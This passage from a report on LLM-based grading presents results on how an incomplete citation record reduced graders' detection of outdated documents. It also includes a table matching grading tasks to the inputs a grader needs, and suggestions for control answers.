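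With a correct record, the four graders each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each grader caught.

| Grader | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
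|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini could identify 23 of the outdated citations from the documents, but caught only one when the record listed them as current. Most of the missed answers passed without comment, so a user wouldn't have known that the record and the documents disagreed. When Shah and colleagues gave the graders a way to report such a conflict, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases and the others rarely or never did.

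The wording "no replacement recorded" was true, but it helped graders recover few of the catches they had lost. Labelling the record as unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, worked much better for the three larger models but also brought back false alarms. Given the record without the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of the 48 documents that a later one had updated but not replaced. With the warning, it wrongly flagged eight, the same number as with no record. The warning seems to have made graders ignore the record rather than weigh it against the documents.

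Keeping the two checks separate is safer. A simple program can look up each citation in the record, while the grader judges the documents without seeing the record. The program would catch all 24 citations whose replacements remained in the record, and the grader would catch others from the documents. Together they would catch 47 of the 48 with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. With the incomplete record in their prompts, Gemini caught 25, GPT-5.5 and Claude 33 each, and Gemma 23. A warning works about as well as separate checks for the three larger models, but Gemma caught only 29 with one. Separate checks do not remove the false alarms that each grader raises from the documents alone, which were between six and nine on the 48 updated documents.

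The test covers one kind of error in one collection, and 24 cases are too few to rank the graders. The drop did recur when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves overlapped. An incomplete list of required items might have a similar effect if the grader checks only for the listed items.

### Which input suits which task

What the grader needs to see depends on where the evidence of an omission would be. If the assistant answered from retrieved passages, the grader needs those same passages, but they won't show whether the search missed a relevant document. Checking for that requires a separate search or a person who knows the collection.

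| Task | What to give the grader | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Question with one right answer | The question and a checked reference answer | The reference is incomplete, or the grader trusts its training instead |
| Summary of a document | The instructions and the full document, without a sample summary | The document is too long for the grader to search well |
| Answer from retrieved passages | The question and all the retrieved passages | The search missed a relevant document |
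| Output that must follow instructions | Every instruction, including any in the system prompt | The grader overlooks some of the constraints |
| Open-ended advice without a source | The question and requirements written by experts | An item missing from the requirements goes unchecked |
| Check against a register or record | The documents, with a separate program to look up the record | False alarms on documents that merely look outdated |

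A few control answers can show whether the chosen input works. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives each grader the case, a reference solution and the essay. It also submits three controls: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The first should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. To test for omissions, a team can add a fourth control, the correct reference solution with one essential point removed. If it scores as high as the intact solution, the grader has missed the gap despite having the information needed to find it.
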